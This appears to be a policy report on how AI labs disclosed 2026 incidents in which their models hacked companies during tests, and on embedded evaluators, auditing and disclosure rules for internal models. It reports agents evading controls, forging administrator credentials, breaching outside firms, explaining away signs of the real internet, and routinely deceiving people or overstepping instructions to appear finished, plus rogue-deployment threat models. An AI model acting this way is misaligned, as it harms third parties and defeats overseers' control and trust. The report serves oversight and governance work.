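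Google took the longest to disclose its incident. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models broke into three companies in May, also during tests by Irregular. Willison (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, writes that Google knew by July but said nothing until the newspaper contacted it. Google's explanation was that the models had done no harm and had stopped once they identified the companies as real.

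| Company | First known incident | Company knew | Public learned | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | July 20 | July 21 | Hugging Face's announcement |
| Anthropic | April | July 24 | July 30 | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Early August | A news report |
| Google | May | July | September 18 | A newspaper's questions |

Anthropic's is the only case in which one company's disclosure clearly led a rival to make its own. Google stayed silent for at least seven weeks after learning of its incidents, even though three competitors had by then acknowledged similar ones. A shared evaluator, Irregular, may have helped the news spread, because once Anthropic named it, reporters had an obvious reason to ask about its other clients.

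Rivals also learned from the disclosures about models they might otherwise never have heard of. OpenAI said on July 21 that the unreleased model was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in August that the two were comparable in scale. Competitors learned of the model between three and twelve weeks after its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) began, and only because it had attacked another company.

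### First accounts and later ones

The companies' first accounts were less alarming than their later ones. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the unusual activity. On August 26, it added that another team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise what those signs meant.

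Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which would be a fault in the model's own behaviour. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic said its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

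Investigations take time, so this need not mean that either company was hiding anything. But OpenAI's full account came more than five weeks after it traced the breach to its own models. California's deadline for incident reports is 15 days, so a report filed on time would have contained the milder version. A rule meant to inform later decisions needs to require updates as well as prompt reports.

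### Why California's rules did not apply

Constantin, citing Politico, reported that none of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta triggered California's law. None of them caused injury or catastrophic harm, so the only kind of critical safety incident that could apply is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

That category doesn't fit Anthropic's or Meta's incidents, in which the models used a connection that people had left open by mistake. OpenAI's case is less clear because its agents evaded controls and forged administrator credentials, which a prosecutor could call deception. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to pass a test rather than to mislead the company.

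SB 53's exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not help OpenAI, because the test measured whether models could attack the software assigned to them, and the earliest breakouts happened in training. It is less clear whether the breach showed the material increase in catastrophic risk that the law requires. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", which suggests a serious danger, but a warning about more capable future models does not show that this one materially increased the risk. OpenAI also did not say in its accounts whether the internal model was above the law's computing threshold. The reported conclusion is therefore plausible for OpenAI, but less certain than it sounds.

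If the law had applied, a report on the July breach would have been due by August 4, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly. If the behaviour that staff saw in late May had counted as a reportable incident, that report would have been due around mid-June, and California could have asked questions in the month before the breach. But competitors learned more, and sooner, from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure than they would have from a confidential report.

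### Two pauses that rivals saw late

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. That run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

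OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the breach, and signs that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level. Axios reported in late July that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, while OpenAI dates its decision on Astra to August 7. The two causes are hard to separate, but given these dates, the breach probably started the pause, and Astra may have prolonged the wider slowdown.

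Anthropic initially seemed not to follow OpenAI. The day after OpenAI published the details, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. On August 31, Anthropic revealed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by then. In early September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) counted Anthropic as the second of the leading labs to reveal a pause, after OpenAI.

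Anthropic attributed its pause to its own incidents. The pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by August 31, so it probably began before OpenAI's detailed announcement on August 18. Anthropic could have heard about OpenAI's pause in July, so the timing doesn't rule out imitation, but it fits equally well with each company deciding independently to pause after a scare of its own.

The details came out too late for either company to use them in deciding whether to stay paused. Earlier, in April, Anthropic froze changes to the tasks and reward systems used in its main reinforcement learning for about a month, after finding that flawed tasks were appearing faster than its checks could catch them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic described the freeze on August 31, about four months later, so a competitor watching it in the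 spring could have thought it was still working at full speed. The state laws require developers to report certain dangers but not slowdowns, and a trigger strategy depends on knowing about both.

Rivals also had little reason to expect Anthropic's pause, so it did little to reassure them about future ones. The company had once promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

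The disclosures had a clearer effect on safety work. Anthropic cited OpenAI's breach as a reason to strengthen its test environments, and used details OpenAI had published to build simulations for testing its own models. Both companies set up systems to detect and stop models that try to escape. These changes are useful even if neither company slows its development of new models.

### The employees' statement and Amodei's essay

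The "Pacing the Frontier" statement came out on July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording.

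Support for the open letter varied between companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a count that put the signatories at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's, using employee numbers from LinkedIn. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was absent.

Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the statement with causing the training pauses. That is doubtful for OpenAI, which said its pause followed the breach and was already talking about the pause within two days of the statement. The breach was also not the only source of the wider demand for pacing, since Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on June 4.

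In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Dario Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind about the speed of AI development because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the OpenAI breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He argued that every frontier company should act as if the breach had happened to it.

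Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Then developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help because some coordination raises legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would let others verify a promise to slow down but would not slow development by itself. Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

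According to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access. This is the clearest example in the episode of one developer publicly matching another's commitment. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, answered "Dario is right" but promised nothing. President Trump rejected the idea within days. On September 17, Grech (2026) noted in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had defended it since.

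Karpf questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Competitors have a similar reason to be suspicious, because the company in front stays in front if everyone slows down equally. A leader's call for restraint is therefore weaker evidence that it is willing to give something up than the same call from a company that is behind.

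### Whether development slowed

OpenAI suffered delays, and its new monitoring still uses extra computing power, which the company estimated in August at roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models themselves used to run. But by September 1 it had restarted its largest paused run, was holding back only some smaller experiments, and planned to release Astra soon. Anthropic had resumed most of its training. The interruptions lasted weeks and affected parts of each company's work.

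Stopping to install better safeguards and then continuing could be what pacing requires, so resuming does not prove that either company was racing again. To judge whether one was, a competitor would need to know whether the safeguards were good enough for the models in training, and the announcements mostly contain the companies' own assessments of that.

There is also no comparison case, such as a similar breach that its developer kept secret, to show how much training the companies would have paused if they had not disclosed the incidents. The overall pace of AI progress does not seem to have fallen during the pauses. Two weeks after OpenAI restarted its large run, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer.

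## Who checks the reports

Rivals have little reason to believe a developer that says it is holding back, since a company that was racing would say the same. An outsider who has seen the evidence can make a false report riskier, and can also vouch for the developer's claims in a way rivals believe, without revealing what the company must keep confidential.

### What a check adds

Suppose developer B thinks there is an even chance that A is holding back, and A announces that it is. If A would say so either way, B has learned nothing. Now suppose an evaluator examines A's internal models and publicly confirms the claim 95 percent of the time if A is holding back, and 50 percent of the time if A is racing. After a confirmation, B can put the chance that A is holding back at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5), or 66 percent. If the evaluator wrongly confirms the claim only 10 percent of the time when A is racing,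 this rises to 90 percent. In the repeated game with noisy reports, the same improvement lowers the minimum δ needed for restraint from 0.71 to 0.56.

The check doesn't have to be very thorough to help. In an earlier example, a racing developer omitted four out of five damaging findings from its report, which made restraint impossible. At δ = 0.9, an evaluator who uncovered 28 percent of those hidden findings would make restraint possible again. But each percentage point that the evaluator added to the false alarm rate would raise the required share by five points.

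Checking gives the developer a reason to be honest only if rivals respond more harshly to an exposed lie than to a confession. If they respond to both by racing forever, the developer loses nothing by hiding a bad finding and hoping no one discovers it. Suppose a confession starts four periods of racing and an exposed lie starts a permanent race. At δ = 0.9, the loss from the four periods is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent, of the loss from the permanent race. The developer then does better to confess if the evaluator would expose a lie at least 34 percent of the time.

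### METR's inspection of four companies

The closest thing to a joint inspection so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, the pilot exercise of early 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested the companies' internal models and could read their chains of thought, the text models produce while reasoning.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions during training runs. This fits the forecast, although METR was writing about agents in internal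 use.

The agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme steps to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks to test its monitoring.

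The companies could refuse to let METR disclose non-public evidence, but they had no editorial control over its public report. A competitor could therefore trust the report's conclusions more than a company's own account. But the conclusions describe the companies as a group, so a competitor could not use them to judge a particular rival's pace. xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part, so the report gave the four companies no information about those competitors.

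The pilot was better timed for internal models than a conventional test is. METR examined whatever models the companies were running during a set period, whether or not they planned to release them. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues against waiting for a model's final version before testing it in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says a test at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development.

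### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions of sensitive material, but Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that it cannot veto METR's conclusions. SecureBio and Accenture also serve as evaluators for Anthropic, which was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

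The first results show how much an outsider can tell rivals about a company's pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. They conducted about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

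METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's capability index were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

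This is an estimate of speed, which none of the mandatory reports provides, and it came out only a week after the fieldwork ended. But it is too imprecise for a trigger strategy. If Anthropic had slowed by a fifth, from 1.9 times its earlier rate to 1.5, the new figure would still be within the confidence interval. A competitor would also need to know whether safety research had sped up to match, since pacing is defined relative to safety.

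Competitors have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, the company said, these details might help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of important evidence it had to leave out.

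That division is reasonable if the aim is restraint, because a rival learns roughly how fast Anthropic is moving without learning how to match its pace. But the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff were unsure how to combine it. A competitor that doubts METR's judgment cannot redo the estimate without seeing that evidence.

METR also checked Anthropic's August risk report, which the company wrote about itself. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied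 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A state official checking the public wording for false statements would probably have found none, but it left out how close Anthropic thought it was to a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Competitors read this on November 5, twelve weeks after the original report and sixteen weeks after the date it covered.

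### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI had said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

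Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has described its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week project, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. The lab gets access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and to records of earlier training and test runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides any requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI granted or refused.

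The arrangement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, so it is nearly useless for monitoring between rivals. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, but a competitor will read only about models it can already buy and test.

Apollo's agreement covers more of the development process. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal deployment. They will look for models that try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. Apollo can publicly explain the limits it worked under, which will help readers judge how far to trust a finding of no problems.

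| Arrangement | Independence | Coverage | Speed | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies | Companies had no editorial control but could withdraw silently | Their most capable internal models | Information 9 to 13 weeks old | Everyone, without most company-specific details |
| METR at Anthropic | No payment and no veto, but Anthropic can redact | Internal models, data and staff | One week after the work ended | Everyone sees the conclusions, few see the key evidence |
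| Transluce at OpenAI | No payment, but OpenAI approves staff and access | A handful of models and selected tests | Six weeks of work, then OpenAI's review | Board committee; the public only for released models |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Can publish the limits on its work | Alignment in training, testing and internal use | Four months of work, then OpenAI's review | The public, after any redactions |

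Sam Altman had promised employee-like access in September, and critics measured the agreements against that promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance.

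OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), a newsletter writer who publishes as thezvi, credits the company with choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. The shortfall matters for restraint between rivals because the pledge was the clearest case of one developer matching another's commitment, and Anthropic can now see that OpenAI has matched it only in part.

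Having METR at both companies could eventually help more than either agreement does alone. An evaluator that works inside two rival companies can apply one standard to both and announce whether each has kept to it. The lysine cartel's members similarly relied on one party to compile their sales figures. Neither company has asked METR to do this, and METR would need permission from both to publish even a one-line comparison based on confidential data.

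Technical tools might reduce the conflict between access and secrecy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware-based methods that would keep both a developer's model and an evaluator's tests private. An evaluator could use such methods to check whether an internal model was above a capability threshold. They would solve only part of the problem, because the company would still choose which model to connect.

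### Who chooses and pays the checker

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how badly an audit can fail when the audited company hires the auditor. Industrial plants there had to submit yearly pollution audits, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative on 473 plants. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The other plants kept the old system.

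Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came more from incentives than from the auditors' character. In response, plants audited under the new rules cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

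Duflo and colleagues changed the assignment, the pay and the repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The repeat measurements would be the hardest to copy for AI. An engineer can return to a chimney with the same instrument, but an internal model may have changed by the following week, and two competent teams can get different scores from the same version. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A developer could allow repeat tests by storing a copy of each model it assesses.

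From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire their own auditors, a system close to Gujarat's old one. The law calls for the auditors to be independent, but an auditor who wants to be hired again the next year has a reason to be lenient. The state could reduce this problem by assigning auditors from an approved list and having a second firm redo a sample of their work.

The embedded evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest because METR and Transluce take no fee for these projects. Anthropic also lists independence among its criteria, meaning that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But an unpaid evaluator still needs the company to grant access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its access at will,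 and the two organisations are too close socially. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

The objection about social ties is serious, and an accountant with such ties might well have to step aside. But METR's November findings suggest that it doesn't simply endorse what Anthropic writes. It published a less reassuring reading of the early warning threshold and disclosed the extent of the redactions. Anthropic's power to end METR's access is less of a problem for rivals than for a regulator. If METR could announce that Anthropic had shut it out, competitors could treat that as a bad report, and Anthropic would know this in advance.

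Keeping auditors independent of developers is difficult in any case, because few people are qualified. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, urges California to strengthen its supply of evaluators and assessors. Since working on that report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has moved to the California office that receives SB 53 filings. The third move may help the state interpret those filings, but a government that wanted to assign auditors at random would currently have few to choose from.

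### California's audit laws

In September 2026, California adopted laws that set standards for how independent outsiders audit and assess AI. The governor's office calls these standards the first of their kind in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Common standards could make audits easier to compare, and OpenAI's reply to its critics suggests this is needed.

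It is unclear whether the laws cover frontier developers' internal models. A standard for auditors can apply to AI products in general without requiring a developer to show anyone an unreleased model, and SB 53 has no such requirement. Rivals would benefit only if auditors had a right to inspect unreleased models and a duty to publish at least a conclusion. Without both, the laws may improve audits but leave the observation delay for internal models unchanged.

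### Employees as a check

An evaluator can examine only the models that the company provides. An employee may know of another one, and may also know that a summary sent to the state left it out. Employees are therefore the best available check on whether a report is complete, which neither invoices nor audits could fully establish for the cartels. OpenAI's approved list of contacts matters because the employee who could tell an assessor the most may not be on it.

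SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against covered safety staff who report a danger or a violation, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. A court can order the developer to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins a case.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Whoever files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors receive the reports and responses at least once a quarter, unless a report accuses them of wrongdoing. Senior managers would then find it harder to claim later that they didn't know about a misleading summary.

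Winshell's criticism of the narrowed eligibility has become more important as companies bring in outsiders. SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, and METR's staff at Anthropic are not Anthropic employees. If an embedded evaluator found a hidden model and told the attorney general, SB 53's whistleblower provisions would not protect the evaluator from losing access. The evaluator would have to rely on the contract with the company, including any confidentiality terms. Extending the protections to embedded evaluators would close this gap without giving anyone a new right to publish trade secrets.

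Even protected whistleblower reports reach competitors slowly, if at all. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of them each year. A rival could learn from the summary that employees somewhere had raised concerns, but not whether those employees' company was racing.

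## Proposals for fuller disclosure of internal deployment

Evaluators and employees can expose a false report only if a developer had to file one, and existing laws require little reporting on internal models. Researchers, campaigners and AI companies have proposed requiring much more. Most proposals would send the new information to a regulator, so rivals would still see little of it.

### What researchers want developers to report

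In a 2025 primer, Stix et al. made an early call for companies to report regularly on their internal models and accept outside oversight of them. In April 2026, Delaney et al. and Charnock et al. set out what such reports should contain.

Delaney and colleagues propose that a company write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The company would have to argue that this use is safe, given the means, motive and opportunity that the model or an insider would have to do harm. For example, a model that can write malicious code has the means to do harm, but has much less opportunity if it can't reach the company's servers.

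As Charnock and colleagues describe the proposal, the company would update its report whenever a change invalidated its safety case, the argument that the model is safe to use. A big jump in capability would require a full report, while after a quarter with little change the company would need to do little more than confirm the previous one. A competitor that saw these reports would learn little about how fast the company was advancing, but something about whether the company believed its safety work had kept up.

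Charnock and colleagues' own design is a list of questions in four categories.

| Category | Example of a disclosure | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Share of the computing power for running models in-house that goes to internal models | Outsiders can follow the pace of internal progress | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Whether models work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days | Outsiders can judge how much harm an accident could do | Competitors learn how the company works |
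| Safety mitigations | How the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers can find them too |
| Governance | Which uses of the model the company prohibits | Outsiders can see whether the company has considered the main dangers | Other companies may use weak practices as an excuse for their own |

If a company can't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would first ask how internal models differ in capability from public ones, what safeguards are in place, which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond to them, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

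The last of these would probably help a competitor most. If the share fell from 80 percent to 10 percent, the company would either be handing much more of its research to AI or checking it less carefully. Either change would be relevant to pacing without showing how good the company's models are.

Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave this a lower priority. The lower priority makes sense for judging danger, but a rival developer needs this information to estimate how long a hidden lead has been growing.

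### When a report falls due

Tying reports to model releases is convenient because companies already test their models and publish system cards then. But companies are also most rushed at release. If a launch has to wait for a report, staff will be under pressure to finish it quickly, even if its quality suffers. Safety researchers may also have to drop more useful work to meet the deadline.

A rule that applies only at release also comes too late for many risks. Thieves can steal a model, and the model can misbehave, while the company is still using it internally. Companies may even come to treat a model as safe because it is unreleased. And if release brings new duties, a company has one more reason not to release its best model.

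Reporting on fixed dates avoids the rush before a launch, but it uses tests of an earlier model as evidence about the current one. This is reasonable if progress is gradual and the safeguards have some margin, ideally enough to cover any model the company might train in the next six months. If AI speeds up research so much that no such margin is possible, companies have to report more often.

An event-based rule can give the earliest warning, but it moves the rush to the start of internal use. It also requires a company to recognise the event. Internal models change continuously, so there may be no obvious day when a new one goes into use.

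The table applies each rule to the earlier example of a model that goes into internal use on April 1, 2027, and reaches customers on October 1.

| Trigger | When the report is due | If the company never releases the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | October 1, after 183 days | No report | Comes after months of internal use |
| Calendar, quarterly | June 30, after 90 days | Still due June 30 | May describe an older version |
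| Event, with four business days to report | April 7, after 6 days | Still due April 7 | The company decides whether there was an event |

Charnock and colleagues would require a report after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The 90-day deadline is a useful backup for monitoring between rivals, because a regulator can see when a quarterly filing is missing. When no event notice arrives, the regulator can't tell whether the company broke the rule or had no significant change to report.

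A narrower rule could cover only an unreleased model that is much more capable than the company's public ones and has been used internally for longer than a set period. The company would describe the model in its next quarterly report. This rule would target hidden leads while requiring few filings, but disclosure could be slow. If the period were 60 days, a model in use from June 1 would pass the limit on July 31, and the report would be due on September 30, 121 days after internal use began.

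### What campaigners and companies have proposed

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law that borrows from US securities law. Listed companies in the US must file quarterly accounts and report certain major events within four business days. Under the blueprint, AI developers would file quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own research, and report any material change within four business days of discovering it.

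ARI wants the reports to rely on figures an inspector can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work and the share of that work's output that a human examines. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI replaced, would only supplement these figures. The rules would cover companies that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would therefore cover a well-funded company that sells nothing, which is exempt from SB 53's fullest duties.

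If the share of a developer's work done autonomously rose from 20 to 50 percent in a month, the government would probably hear of it within days, but rivals would not, because the filings are confidential. The public would get summaries covering only safety, evaluation and oversight, and a yearly government report that combines the companies' data.

Rivals could still learn from the safety frameworks, which the government would publish. ARI wants these to include the conditions under which a developer would stop development. A competitor could read those conditions in advance but might not find out when they had been met.

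In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups also asked for more examination of models before internal as well as external deployment.

Anthropic proposes making more of the information public. The company supported the state transparency laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough because AI is advancing quickly. Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block or deter dangerous deployments, with fines based on a company's global revenue.

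The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would require public risk reports at least every six months. The reports would cover every model a developer offers to outsiders and any "substantially riskier" model it uses internally. Automated AI research is one of the framework's four risks, so an internal model that greatly accelerated research should count as substantially riskier. Developers could redact trade secrets, but readers should still be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the overall risk as someone with full access. An independent evaluator would review each report and its redactions, and publish that review.

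This gives rivals much more information than ARI's plan does, but slowly. Anthropic's own August report covered the period to July 15. If the next report came six months later, with the same gap between the end of the period and publication, a model that went into use on July 16 could go undisclosed for about seven months. thezvi says a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

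The August report also shows the problem with publishing test scores. On one measure, Model 2 was about a month ahead of Mythos 5. But thezvi notes that on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 only 50.3 percent. A competitor could read the report as evidence of a small lead or a large one, and might take more risks if it concluded that the race was close.

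It is unclear how hard Anthropic will push for its June framework. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than a bill already in Congress and argues that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

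OpenAI has made a narrower proposal. In August, according to The Next Web, the company asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defines as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

That definition covers the breach of Hugging Face but might not cover the warning signs in late May, when OpenAI's agents got around the company's own restrictions. However, OpenAI also asked for stronger protection of internal security controls. The change would close a gap in the law, but a model that doubled the speed of OpenAI's research without attacking anyone would not count as an incident. Unless California also changed its confidentiality rules, competitors would see the reports only as part of a yearly total.

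### The bills in Congress

Three federal proposals go beyond reporting. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require advanced models to be evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would do little to reveal models that developers do not plan to release, and it could encourage developers to keep models internal for longer.

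Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. A supporter's description of an earlier version, carried by Capitol Releases, mentions transparency reports before deployment and reports of serious incidents. How much rivals could learn would depend largely on whether "deployment" included internal use, as it explicitly does in ARI's blueprint.

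The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, deals with internal models most directly. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal and external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, could also require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop models. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI's power to require human oversight would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

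A legal limit on growth could give rivals the shared threshold that a trigger strategy needs, provided CAISI published the limits and reported which companies complied. The government could also enforce the limits, so restraint would depend less on what rivals did. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

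| Proposal | Trigger | Information about internal models | Recipient | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Riskier internal use, or a change that invalidates the safety case | Argument that the use is safe | Mainly regulators | Depends on the event |
| Charnock and colleagues | Significant change or 90 days | Answers in four categories | Public summary, with details for regulators and trusted outsiders | 90 days |
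| ARI | Each quarter, or a material change | Automation of research and human oversight | Government, with a public summary on safety | Four business days after discovering a material change |
| Anthropic | Every six months | Capabilities and risks of substantially riskier models | Public, with redactions | About seven months, with a one-month gap |
| OpenAI's request | Security incident in training or testing | The incident | California | 15 days from discovery, under the current deadline |
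| SAFE AI Act | Before internal deployment | Government test results | Government | None for the government |

### A public record of conduct

Anthropic's plan would reveal developers' capabilities to rivals, which can make a close race more dangerous, while ARI's would reveal very little to them. In an intermediate design, developers could send full reports to a regulator, which would publish only a few standard facts about each company's conduct.

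| Public fact | What the regulator keeps confidential |
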